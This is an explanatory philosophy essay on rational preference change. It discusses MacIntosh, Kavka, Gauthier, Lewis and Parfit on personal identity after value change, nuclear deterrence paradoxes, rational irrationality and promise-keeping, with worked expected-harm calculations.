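For some preferences, it doesn't matter whether the holder survives. MacIntosh describes someone with a contagious disease who can save other people only by burning his own body. If he most prefers to save them, it is rational for him to do it, although he won't exist to appreciate the result. But the collector wants to have the marbles himself, so he needs to survive the change.

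MacIntosh tests this with an extreme case. A leader, like Christ, wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. He can deter a hostile empire from attacking his people only by coming to prefer to retaliate if it does. He would have to acquire the values of Dr Strangelove, the nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film. MacIntosh describes Christ as loving people and Strangelove as loving violence on provocation, a difference so great that whoever has the new values seems not to be Christ.

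This leader has less need to survive than the collector does, because he wants there to be less harm, whoever brings that about. If the change ended his existence and put a Strangelove in his place, it could still serve his preference, just as burning his body serves the sick man's. MacIntosh reports that Gregory Kavka regarded modifying oneself as one way of arranging retaliation, alongside others such as handing the decision to a machine or another person. The Strangelove case matters here mainly as a test of how much change a person can survive. If the leader can survive becoming a Strangelove, the collector can probably survive a new attitude to marbles.

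Some theories of identity hold that having the same body or soul makes someone the same person, so a change in preferences doesn't threaten identity. MacIntosh supposes, for the sake of argument, that a psychological connection is also necessary. His reply depends on how the change comes about, not on the leader's memories and beliefs staying the same, since a man with new values may remember the same events differently.

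MacIntosh contrasts two ways the leader could get Strangelove's values. In one, somebody chemically wipes his brain against his will and reconditions it, and MacIntosh thinks the result isn't Christ. In the other, the leader sees that preferring to retaliate would prevent harm, and his values change for that reason. MacIntosh thinks this man is still Christ, because revising one's attitudes for reasons is characteristic of being a person. He even says that a psychologically frozen person would be broken in a way that threatened her being a person.

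The comparison with belief gives this some support. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant innocent until she sees a fingerprint report, and then thinks him guilty. Her new belief contradicts her old one, but she is obviously the same juror. The two beliefs are connected because she changed her mind in response to the evidence. MacIntosh proposes a similar connection between desires, in which the earlier desire causes the later one because it justifies it. On his account, a later person is the same as an earlier one to the extent that the later person's attitudes developed by rational steps from the earlier person's.

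But the juror keeps almost everything else about her, including the concern for truth that made her change her mind, while the leader gives up the concern that made him change his. MacIntosh could say that the leader keeps his rationality, which MacIntosh counts as part of what makes someone the person he is. Every other rational person shares this trait, though, so it can't distinguish the leader from them. The link to his earlier self has to be the particular history that led from one set of values to the other.

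### Parfit's account of survival

Parfit's psychological account places no such weight on rational change. Parfit (1973) begins with certain direct relations, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later act, and different expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness means that particular direct relations hold over time, and continuity means that a chain of them holds. Both come in degrees. Parfit later combined them in what he called Relation R. According to Steuwer's *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (2020), Parfit argued that this relation, "with any cause", is what matters in concern for one's own future, and that identity isn't. MacIntosh also uses the term Relation R but treats the relation as what makes someone the same person.

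Parfit and MacIntosh would therefore describe the leader differently. After his change, he may remember his earlier life, but he has lost his hatred of harm, which was a central trait. On Parfit's account, he is less closely connected to his earlier self, however the change came about. If captors altered his values but left his memories alone, the connection might be as close as if he had reasoned his way to the new values. On MacIntosh's account, the captors may have made a new person.

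The Strangelove case also looks less alarming when we treat connectedness as a matter of degree. A minimal revision would change the leader's behaviour only if the attack came, and he would still hate harm in every other situation, so he would lose much less connectedness than MacIntosh's comparison suggests. The collector would lose even less, unless his life was mostly about marbles.

### Changing by pill

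MacIntosh's account works best for an agent whose preferences change directly when she sees a reason. But he also allows arranged changes, and in the 1992 paper he describes conditioning as a non-rational process. His 1993 example of a change that might create a new person is involuntary chemical brainwashing. The pill the leader swallows and the drug a captor injects could be the same chemical and have the same effect on the leader's brain.

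MacIntosh could point out that the leader's hatred of harm gave him a good reason to take the pill, and that he took it for that reason. His old values therefore justified the new ones and helped cause them, though only through the drug. The captive's old values did neither. On this reading, an arranged change counts as rational evolution as long as the person arranged it for good reasons.

Kavka would probably not accept this. As MacIntosh explains Kavka's view, an agent who arranges to change treats himself as a mechanism that needs rewiring. He may be rational when he makes the arrangements, but not while the process alters him. A variation on the case supports Kavka. Suppose the leader swallows the pill by mistake, thinking it is aspirin. He ends up with the same values as if he had taken it deliberately, but nothing justified them. It is hard to believe that his survival depends on whether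 he knew what the pill was.

Pills can also go wrong. In a note to the 2001 paper, MacIntosh accepts that it can be rational to take a pill that may make one act irrationally, if taking it gives one's present desires the best chance of being satisfied. Suppose the leader's pill has a nine in ten chance of giving him the preference that deters attack, and a one in ten chance of giving him a taste for unprovoked war. Taking it might still be his best option. If choosing the change for good reasons is enough to preserve his identity, he survives either way, but if his old values would also have to recommend the new ones, his survival depends on luck.

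MacIntosh can avoid this problem more easily, because he doesn't think that every non-rational change ends a person. He grants that people survive the onset of neuroses and psychoses, and thinks that the exact boundary is a matter for stipulation. His advice about careers also assumes that people survive changes they didn't reason their way into, since the person who expects biology to make him want children is planning for his own future.

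If these people survive, so can someone who takes a pill. But then something other than rational evolution, perhaps memory or bodily continuity, must be enough for survival, and the captive could survive in the same way. This fits how people ordinarily think about brainwashing. If kidnappers changed a woman's loyalties, her family would want her back and wouldn't regard her as dead. MacIntosh would have to give up the sharp contrast between his two routes to Strangelove's values. He could still answer the objection, since the collector only needs to survive his change of preference, which he can do whether he reasons his way into hating marbles or pays a hypnotist.

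## Nuclear deterrence and the preference to retaliate

Even if a leader can survive coming to prefer retaliation, she still needs a reason to prefer it. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a situation that might give her one. A superpower believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep its rival from attacking. Leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff, so the superpower has to really intend to retaliate. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Retaliation would also punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world, but Kavka supposes that the moral reasons against it would be conclusive.

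He adds that the intention to retaliate must be very likely to prevent the attack, and that retaliating must do about as much harm as the attack, or less. He thinks few real situations meet all these conditions, since bluffing is usually a promising option.

MacIntosh simplifies the case by giving the leader only one relevant preference, for as little harm as possible to everyone. He also supposes that there will be no later attacks to deter, so retaliating can only add to the harm. The leader is then in a paradoxical choice situation, because by her own ranking she does best to intend to retaliate but, if the attack comes, does best not to retaliate.

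Kavka mainly asked what it would be morally right for the leader to do, and MacIntosh asked what it would be rational for her to do. David Lewis distinguishes the two questions in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), but thinks they have the same answer when the agent's ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them inefficiently. The leader who wants the least harm fits this description, so we can compare the answers about morality with the answers about rationality.

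### Right to intend, wrong to carry out

Kavka thinks it is right for the leader to form the intention. He assumes that when great harm and serious injustice are at stake, a person should do whatever has the highest expected utility, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to. But the rival responds to a deterrent intention itself, and if deterrence works, the leader never performs the act. So she can want to have the intention without wanting to carry it out.

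She may still be unable to form the intention to retaliate. A rational person's intention to do something has to be based on her view of the reasons for doing it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. If she is disposed to retaliate anyway, either she doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive and so isn't moral, or she does and so isn't rational. She could force herself to pledge to retaliate, but Kavka thinks she would only be trying to intend it.

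She can instead arrange to become someone who would retaliate. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. Kavka thinks she would be deliberately corrupting herself, because her future self would give the wrong weight to innocent lives.

Lewis agrees that it can be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to carry it out. He sees no inconsistency in this, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different acts. He thinks the person who forms the intention is partly good and partly evil, because she has done her best to protect her country and is now ready to commit a massacre. In his view, only a last judgment would require a single verdict on her.

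### Gauthier's link between dispositions and acts

David Gauthier's 1984 paper "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" gives a different answer. In the conference version to which Lewis replied, Gauthier claimed that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the reasoning, which comes down to three steps:

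1. Forming the intention to retaliate maximises, so it is rational.
2. It can't be rational to intend an irrational act.
3. So retaliating must be rational, even though it doesn't maximise.

Lewis rejects the second step. Kavka accepts that a rational agent can't intend what she sees conclusive reasons not to do, but concludes that this leader can't rationally intend to retaliate. To defend the third step, Gauthier needs a new standard for acts. He proposes that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt, and that adopting a disposition is rational if it maximises. The leader still prefers the least possible harm as she launches the missiles, but her act is rational because of the disposition behind it.

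The philosopher Mark Vorobej objected that this standard doesn't support retaliating. The leader maximises by being disposed to retaliate before the attack, but by being disposed not to after it, even before she launches anything. If rational acts express maximising dispositions, she should then replace the first disposition with the second. The rival can foresee this, so he has no reason to fear her initial disposition to retaliate.

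Gauthier answered that she took the possibility of failure into account when she adopted the disposition, so reconsidering it later would count that possibility twice. MacIntosh replies that her situation has changed, because the disposition could still prevent an attack when she adopted it but now can only cause more harm.

MacIntosh also considers treating the disposition as irrevocable, like a doomsday machine inside her head. This would frighten the rival, but it would no longer be clear that she chooses to retaliate when the time comes. MacIntosh compares her to a poisoner who repents after his victim has swallowed the poison, for which there is no antidote. The poisoner killed freely, but he is no longer choosing to kill as the victim dies. Gauthier later gave up the view that carrying out such a threat is rational.

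### Coming to prefer retaliation

MacIntosh wants to keep Gauthier's conclusion without his new standard. He thinks the leader should come to prefer retaliating, for its own sake, if the attack comes, while otherwise still preferring the least harm. Making this change best satisfies her old ranking, and retaliating after an attack would best satisfy her new one. She can also sincerely intend to retaliate, because that is what she would most want to do if attacked.

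| | Is it right or rational for her to become ready to retaliate? | If deterrence fails, is it right or rational to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Yes, but only by arranging her own corruption | No |
| Lewis | Yes | No |
| Gauthier (1984) | Yes | Yes, because the act expresses a disposition she was rational to adopt |
| MacIntosh | Yes, by changing her preferences | Yes, because it maximises on the preferences she now has |

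All four think she should become ready to retaliate if she can, but they disagree about how she can do it and what to say about her if the attack comes. A ban on self-undermining preference change would rule out MacIntosh's answer, because the agent's preference for the least harm leads her to give up always preferring the least harm.

### When the change reduces expected harm

Let h be the harm an attack would do and r the further harm of retaliating. Let p0 be the probability of an attack if the leader keeps her present ranking P, and p1 the probability if she adopts the retaliatory ranking Q. If we count each unit of harm as −1,

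E(P, P) = −p0 × h

E(P, Q) = −p1 × (h + r).

If she keeps P, an attack does only its own harm, because she won't retaliate. If she adopts Q, any attack leads to both harms. So the change serves P better if

p1 × (h + r) < p0 × h.

Suppose h and r are both 50, the rival will certainly attack if she keeps P, and adopting Q reduces the probability of attack to 0.01. Expected harm then falls from 50 to 1. When h and r are equal, adopting Q reduces expected harm only if it cuts the probability of attack by more than half. If retaliating would do nine times as much harm as the attack, adopting Q must cut that probability by more than nine tenths.

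MacIntosh does the calculation differently. He gives the retaliatory preference a 0.99 chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 0.01 chance of leading to 100. He puts the result at 97.9, although 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 is 98. He then compares it with the 50 units of harm that the leader would prevent by not retaliating after an attack.

The slip of 0.1 doesn't matter, but the sum also measures harm from two starting points. It counts the 100 harms saved relative to the worst case, in which both sides strike, and the 100 harms caused relative to a world with no harm. If we measure everything from the worst case, adopting Q saves 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, while being attacked and not retaliating saves 50. The difference is 49, the same as the difference between expected harms of 50 and 1.

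A more serious problem is that MacIntosh's method compares adopting Q with refraining after an attack, when there may be no attack if the leader keeps P. This makes no difference in MacIntosh's example, where an attack is certain unless she adopts Q, but it can in others. Suppose the probability of attack is 0.1 if she keeps P and 0.06 if she adopts Q. The method gives adopting Q a value of 0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 100 = 88, which is still more than 50. But adopting Q would raise expected harm from 5 to 6, so she should keep P.

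She has to compare the rankings before any attack, because only then can changing her ranking prevent one. After an attack, P always ranks not retaliating higher, since retaliating adds r and refraining adds nothing. The sum already includes the harm she may do, as p1 × r, so P's ranking after an attack is not a further reason against adopting Q. Nor is her dislike of retaliation, since, as MacIntosh points out, she dislikes it only because of the harm it causes.

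The same calculation supports Kavka's argument that a good person can both bluff and try to corrupt herself, which answers the objection that she would probably fail to corrupt herself and would do better to bluff. Suppose that bluffing alone leaves a 0.5 probability of attack, for an expected harm of 25, and that a re-education programme has a one in five chance of giving her the retaliatory preference. Entering the programme, and continuing to bluff if it fails, reduces the expected harm to 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.2, so the attempt is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

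But she has to compare the change with every alternative, not just with doing nothing. If an automatic machine would also reduce the probability of attack to 0.01, expected harm would be 1 whether she installed the machine or changed her preferences. A ban on changing her preferences would then leave her no worse off. It would make her worse off only if the other ways of deterring the rival were unavailable or worked less well.

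Lewis thinks that this was true of the actual nuclear deterrence of the time, and that the paradox was irrelevant to it. After a nuclear attack, the American commander-in-chief would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might save some of it by destroying unfired Soviet weapons. So he could never be sure that retaliating would be useless. In Lewis's view, an intention to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right was frightening enough to deter an attack, and an intention to go further would have been needlessly dangerous.

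Lewis thinks p0 is already low without the extra intention. If p0 were 0.02, and a preference for useless retaliation reduced it to 0.015, expected harm would rise from 1 to 1.5. MacIntosh's argument concerns a leader who has no adequate alternative, but Lewis gives good reasons to doubt that real leaders were in that position.

### After deterrence fails

Suppose the leader adopts Q and the rival attacks anyway. She acquired her preference for retaliation to prevent this attack, but it doesn't lapse when it stops being useful, because it is basic, like the teenager's.

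The self-maximising test gives the same result. Suppose that after an attack, Q assigns a value of 1 to retaliating and 0 to not retaliating. If she keeps Q, she will retaliate, so E(Q, Q) = 1. If she goes back to P, she won't, so E(Q, P) = 0. Q therefore passes the test. Going back would be better according to P, but she no longer has that ranking. Gauthier's leader differs because she wants the least harm throughout, which gives her a reason to abandon the disposition.

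Like the collector's hatred of marbles, Q can still fail the test if someone makes the leader a new offer. MacIntosh imagines someone who, worried about the leader's character, stops her from retaliating but offers to retaliate on her behalf if she comes to want no further harm. Now E(Q, Q) = 0 and E(Q, P) = 1, so she should become a pacifist to get her revenge.

One might object that she is now controlled by a single rogue preference and is no more rational than a machine that launches missiles automatically. MacIntosh answers that she accepted the preference knowingly and that, if she retaliates, she does what she most wants to do, all things considered.

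This answer depends on how well the new preference fits with her others. Lewis recognised that an intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so someone who gave herself the intention to retaliate would also give herself a desire that makes retaliating rational. But he thought that if this desire didn't fit with her other desires, acting on it would be only minimally rational, because it wouldn't serve her desires as a whole. MacIntosh replies that she should revise her whole ranking, so that retaliation comes first after an attack and the least harm comes first otherwise.

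This makes her ranking consistent, but Lewis may have wanted more than consistency. The leader would still do a great deal to save the children of an enemy city from a flood. After an attack, she would want to kill the same children, and nothing else she cares about would explain why. A minimal revision makes this worse because it leaves her other values unchanged, so none of them supports the exception. MacIntosh has answered Lewis if coherence requires only a consistent ranking, but not if a person's desires also have to make sense together.

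Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, mentions a more direct objection, that a rational agent may not be able to have senseless revenge as an end. This assumes that rationality requires more than serving whatever ends one has. MacIntosh doubts that any objective values exist to supply the extra requirement. He adds that if they do exist, they may oblige the agent to acquire the retaliatory preference because of the harm it prevents. But this supports only acquiring the preference. Kavka and Lewis already agree that the agent should make herself ready to retaliate, and still think that retaliating would be wrong.

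### Attackers whom no threat would stop

After an attack, the leader may also learn that her rival was certain to attack no matter what she preferred. Her preference then had no chance of preventing the attack, so retaliating seems especially pointless. But if she has come to prefer retaliating against anyone who attacks, she will still want to retaliate.

MacIntosh concludes that the agent should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers who were sensitive to threats, meaning that her readiness to retaliate made them less likely to attack. She should still prefer the least harm when dealing with other attackers. This loses no deterrence, because the threat of retaliation would not have deterred them anyway.

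Suppose the rival has a 0.2 probability of being locked into attacking and a 0.8 probability of being sensitive to threats. A threat-sensitive rival will certainly attack if she keeps her present ranking, and will attack with probability 0.01 if she is ready to retaliate. As before, h and r are both 50.

| Her ranking | Expected harm from a locked-in rival | Expected harm from a threat-sensitive rival | Total |
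|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her present ranking | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 50 |
| Prefers to retaliate against any attacker | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Prefers to retaliate only against threat-sensitive attackers | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.8 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.8 | 10.8 |

The cruder preference adds 10 units of expected harm (the probability of a locked-in rival multiplied by r) and prevents nothing in return. If half of possible rivals were locked in, the cruder preference would be slightly worse than her present ranking, with an expected harm of 50.5 instead of 50, while the selective preference would still reduce expected harm to 25.5. So by her original ranking, the cruder preference fails the self-maximising test whenever she could have the selective one instead.

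Even with the selective preference, the leader should sometimes retaliate when deterrence fails. Deterring someone, in MacIntosh's sense, means making him less likely to attack, and a threat-sensitive rival still has a 0.01 chance of attacking. If he does, the leader should retaliate, although this will do as little good as it would against a locked-in rival.

She must also be able to tell the two kinds of rival apart. MacIntosh assumes that a rival can't help being one or the other, so a threat-sensitive rival can't lock himself in to escape retaliation, but he might still pretend to be locked in. Suppose this pretence always fools her, and that knowing this makes a threat-sensitive rival attack with probability 0.3. This would add 0.8 × 0.3 × 50 = 12 to the expected harm, bringing the total to 22, which is worse than the 20.8 she would get by preferring to retaliate against everyone. The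 exemption is therefore an improvement only if evidence of being locked in is hard enough to fake.

Gauthier's theory may need the same exemption. If a disposition counts as maximising because of the evidence the leader had when she adopted it, learning later that the rival was locked in doesn't show that it was irrational. She would then have to retaliate against him too, unless her disposition included an exception for such rivals from the start.

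### Is the change a corruption?

Kavka thinks that the leader would make herself a worse person, and perhaps an irrational one. MacIntosh sorts the changes that Kavka might have in mind into three kinds:

- She arranges to act against her preferences, so that she will retaliate although she prefers not to.
- She adds a preference for retaliating and a tendency to act on it, while her preferences as a whole still favour not retaliating.
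- She changes her preferences or beliefs so thoroughly that retaliating maximises according to her new outlook.

MacIntosh accepts that the first two make the agent irrational, because they lead her to act against what she prefers on balance. He says the same about changing a belief because the new one would be useful, such as coming to think that retaliating would do no harm. Beliefs have to follow the evidence, but he sees no similar standard that a change of preferences would violate. The only standard Kavka could use is the agent's old ranking, and that ranking recommended the change.

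This is a good reply to the charge that she becomes irrational. But when Kavka calls the change a corruption, he mainly means that she comes to value retribution above the lives of innocent people. That can be a moral fault even if she reasons well from her new preferences.

Kavka's moral objection involves three principles that most people would accept:

- The Wrongful Intentions Principle says that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong.
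- According to the Right-Good Principle, an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.
- The Virtue Preservation Principle forbids deliberately losing or reducing one's own moral virtue.

His case seems to provide a counterexample to each of them. It is right for the leader to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. A good and rational person can't form that intention, even though forming it is right, so the leader may have a duty to make herself less virtuous in order to form it. Kavka even argues that a partly corrupt leader who already intends to retaliate might be wrong to reform. He thinks the first principle, considered on its own, should have an exception for deterrent intentions, but he finds exceptions to the other two much harder to accept.

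The philosopher Thomas Nagel apparently thought that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity was incoherent, because a person who does what is justified keeps her integrity. Kavka answers that someone can lose her virtue without doing anything wrong, by rightly starting a process that later makes her a worse person.

MacIntosh replies that a leader who cares most about keeping her character doesn't face the dilemma. Her wish to keep it counts against the change, just as the teenager's wish to stay as he was counted against his. With the original numbers, she has no reason to change only if keeping her character is worth at least 49 units of harm to her, which means valuing her own virtue almost as highly as preventing a nuclear attack. This isn't irrational on MacIntosh's theory, but it is hard to see as morally admirable. Kavka suspects that a person who refuses to corrupt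 herself, and so lets the disaster happen, cares too much about her own purity. MacIntosh's reply therefore doesn't show that a good leader would avoid the conflict.

He also suggests how the leader could change without becoming immoral. Perhaps a moral agent is someone who starts with good values and reasons correctly from them, even when this leads her to replace them. The leader would then still be good after the change, because her concern to prevent harm led her to want retaliation. On this view, the three principles require of her only what good reasoning from her original values supports.

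This makes her goodness depend on her history. Someone who had always loved revenge could have the same preferences about retaliating and be just as willing to kill innocent people, but on this view only he would be wicked. Lewis considers a similar idea about a person who sells his soul to the Devil to save seven others. Perhaps he isn't really damned, because he became like the damned for a noble reason. Lewis calls this "small comfort", since the person in himself is now just like them.

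Kavka and MacIntosh also disagree about how easily a good person would change. Kavka imagines one leader who corrupts herself to prevent a disaster and another who sincerely tries to do the same but fails. He thinks we would admire the second more, because the first leader's success makes us wonder how good she was to begin with. MacIntosh thinks that wanting to minimise harm should make it easier to become someone who would sometimes prefer to do harm. That may be true of an ideally rational agent whose only concern is the total amount of harm. But a real person who hates harm is usually also horrified by killing, and her horror doesn't disappear when she sees that losing it would save lives.

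## The armed robber and immunity to threats

Just as a leader can come to prefer retaliation so that her threats will work, a person can change himself so that other people's threats stop working on him. Parfit (1984) describes such a case in *Reasons and Persons*, taking the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he has the gold in five minutes.

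If the owner opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably shoot one child to show that he is serious. So the owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so the robber should kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to continue. Since threats no longer have any effect, the robber can only leave. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who is too irrational to write down the car's number plate.

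### Rational irrationality

Parfit thinks that it is rational for the owner to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality", and uses it to reject the tempting principle that if it is rational for someone to give himself a motive, and would be irrational for him to get rid of it, then he can't be irrational in acting on it. The owner would be foolish to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but he still acts irrationally under the drug's influence.

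The owner therefore can't avoid acting irrationally. It would be irrational to leave the drug in the bottle, and if he drinks it he will do irrational things. Parfit doesn't think this counts against a theory of rationality. The theory still identifies the better option, which is to drink.

His other example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate believes that a rational person does what is best for herself and that only happiness is good for her, so she thinks it is irrational to work this hard. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. She therefore has no reason to weaken the desire, and Parfit thinks she needn't regard herself as irrational for having it.

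MacIntosh's agents are more like Kate than like the drugged man. Kate does what she most wants, so by MacIntosh's standard her long hours are rational. Parfit's verdict on those hours assumes that we should judge her acts by her happiness instead of her preferences. The drugged man acts against his preferences, since he wants his children to live yet invites the robber to kill them. MacIntosh can agree with Parfit about the drugged man, because MacIntosh accepts that it can be rational to take a pill that may make you act irrationally.

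### Dying for a coconut

Gauthier couldn't easily agree, because he held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. He replied that the owner's crazy behaviour is rational, since it convinces the robber that threats are useless. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit changes the story so that the robber sees the owner drink the drug and knows what it does. The owner now achieves nothing by burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but Gauthier's theory still implies that this is rational.

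Parfit's main counterexample has two people on a desert island, each able to tell what the other is disposed to do. One, the bomber, tries to enslave the other, the islander, by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The islander can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the islander gives him a coconut.

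Gauthier at first accepted that the islander should ignore this threat too, even though the islander knows that doing so will kill him. He later said that a person should act on a disposition only if he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The islander seems to have lost that reason. But Parfit then supposes that the islander would have died some time ago without the disposition, so acquiring it did make his life go better. In this version, rescuers have also just landed, so the islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised principle still implies that the islander should refuse and die. Parfit sees no reason for him to keep acting on a disposition merely because it once saved his life.

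Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. This would let the islander give up the coconut, but it would undermine Gauthier's argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they negotiate an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, a person may do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break his promise in secret.

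### The islander with new preferences

MacIntosh thinks the islander should change his preferences. Suppose that by his original ranking P, freedom is worth 100, slavery 10 and death 0. If he keeps P, the bomber enslaves him, so E(P, P) = 10. Under a new ranking Q, he would rather refuse any demand backed by a threat than stay alive. There is a 2% chance that the bomber lapses and threatens him anyway, in which case the islander will refuse, because that is what he most wants to do, and die. Otherwise the bomber leaves him alone, so E(P, Q) = 98. P fails the self-maximising test because, by P's own ranking, the islander does better with Q.

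This answers part of Parfit's criticism. Under Gauthier's theory, an act can be rational even when the agent is trying to frustrate his own aims, which MacIntosh's theory rules out. But MacIntosh still has to accept that the islander is rational to die over a coconut while his rescuers are on the beach.

A minimal revision would often avoid this result. The islander needs to refuse threats only while giving in would lead to slavery, so he could make an exception for threats that come after rescuers have arrived. An exception for lapses would be riskier, because the bomber could fake one. Parfit excludes such exceptions by supposing that no qualified disposition to ignore threats would have protected the islander as well as an unqualified one. If so, MacIntosh has to accept the islander's death as rational.

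Whether this refutes MacIntosh depends on whether a basic preference can itself be irrational. Parfit held that our reasons for wanting something come from facts about the thing we want. The islander would die and gain nothing by refusing the coconut, so on Parfit's view it is irrational for him to want to refuse, however useful the preference has been. Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume think that nothing about an object makes it rational or irrational to want it for its own sake, so they can only say that the islander was unlucky.

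MacIntosh argues against views like Parfit's in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. The argument applies to any theory on which a rational agent must always aim at some good X and never intend to act against it. For any such X, we can imagine a situation in which the best way to promote X is to form a conditional intention to act against it. Suppose a hypnotist could give the agent this intention. According to the theory, she should visit him because this promotes X, but she should also not visit him because she would come away with a forbidden intention. MacIntosh concludes that the theory contradicts itself, and that there can be no aim that rational people must always have.

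The robbery case suggests a reply. Parfit condemns what the owner does under the drug but not the decision to take it. Similarly, someone who believes in a permanent aim can approve of visiting the hypnotist and still think the resulting intention is irrational. The contradiction arises only if a rule against having an intention also forbids causing oneself to have it. MacIntosh assumes that it does, but Parfit's example is a good reason to doubt this.

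MacIntosh also suggests how people come to have moral aims. Small children mostly want things for themselves, and they are bad at hiding it. Their parents withhold approval and trust until the children care about fairness for its own sake, which gives the children a practical reason to change what they want. He thinks an adult who needs to make a threat can have the same kind of reason to change again, so a person could lose a moral aim through the process that gave it to him. But someone who believes in permanent aims could say that the parents helped the child notice reasons he already had, and that the adult stops noticing them.

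### Promises without failed threats

In 1994 Gauthier revised his theory so that it would support keeping promises without supporting useless retaliation. As MacIntosh explains the revision, a person should form an intention only if she expects that carrying it out would leave her better off than if she had never formed it. When the time comes, she should carry it out only if she still expects this.

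Suppose a farmer's neighbour will help with her harvest today if she promises to help with his next week. His help is worth 5 to her, and helping him will leave her 2 worse off. If she keeps her promise she gains 3, compared with nothing if she had never made it. So she should keep it, although she would gain 5 by breaking it. In the earlier deterrence example, by contrast, a leader who carries out her failed threat ends up with 100 units of harm, when she would have had 50 if she had never made it. She should therefore not retaliate, and so can't sincerely intend to.

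Some promises fail in the same way. Suppose the neighbour is 80% likely to help if the farmer commits herself to helping him whatever he does, and less likely otherwise. The commitment has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, so it is a good bet. But if he lets her down and she helps him anyway, she loses 2, so under Gauthier's rule she can't make the commitment. Gauthier accepted this consequence. MacIntosh objects that the rule makes people turn down bets that are clearly worth taking, including a threat that would almost certainly prevent an attack.

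The revised theory also seems to give the wrong answer about Parfit's islander. If he had never become a threat-ignorer, he would already be dead. Even if he refuses the coconut and dies now, he will have done better than that, so the rule still implies he should refuse.

MacIntosh's main objection is the one Vorobej made about retaliation. It applies to promises too, under both of Gauthier's theories. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do better to intend to stay at home next week. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

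| Theory | Keeping a promise once the other person has helped | Carrying out a failed threat | MacIntosh's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received theory: acts are rational only if they maximise | Irrational if breaking it pays better | Irrational | Agents lose the benefits of promises and threats |
| Gauthier (1984) | Rational if it maximised to form the intention | Rational on the same condition | Agents have reason to drop the intention once it has had its effect |
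| Gauthier (1994) | Rational if she is still better off than if she had never promised | Irrational | Agents have the same reason to drop a promise, and can't make useful threats |
| MacIntosh | Rational because she now prefers to keep it | Rational because she now prefers to carry it out | The new preferences give her no reason to go back |

The received theory already gives MacIntosh's answers if the agent can take a pill that changes her preferences, because each of her choices then maximises according to the preferences she has at the time. MacIntosh adds only the claim that a fully rational agent would change her preferences without the pill.

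### Success as a test of rationality

MacIntosh compares these theories using a test from Gauthier, under which the correct theory is the one that makes a person's life go best, judged by her own desires, if she follows it. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek asks whether this kind of success can show that a way of choosing is rational.

Verbeek discusses an objection from the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks we have to discover which way of choosing is rational and can't settle it by choosing whichever one benefits us. Parfit makes a similar point using a demon imagined by Gauthier, who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who are wearing pink bow ties can act rationally, that belief would be useful but still false.

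Gauthier replied that beliefs and actions differ in this respect. Someone might recognise that her life would go better if she held a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Verbeek's example is a woman in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed. But Gauthier thought nobody could recognise that an act would make her life go better and still reject it as irrational using procedures that aim at success. Verbeek thinks this comparison is unfair, because beliefs aim at truth, not at a better life. Nobody can recognise that a belief is true and still reject it using procedures that aim at truth, so the two cases are alike.

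If Verbeek is right, a rational way of choosing may sometimes fail, just as careful reasoning sometimes leads to a false belief. Success also doesn't prove that a way of choosing is rational. Verbeek requires only that a person be justified in believing that her way of choosing will succeed.

He also points out that there may be no best outcome by which to measure success. In one of his examples, an agent doesn't know how likely three events are, and chooses the lottery that minimises her maximum possible regret. Her regret is the difference between what she wins and the most she could have won from the other lotteries given the same event.

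| Lottery | First event | Second event | Third event | Greatest regret with all three available | Greatest regret with only A and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

She prefers A when all three are available. If she gives up B and then has to choose between A and C, she prefers C, which was her last choice of the three. We can't say a plan succeeds by getting her A until we decide which comparison matters.

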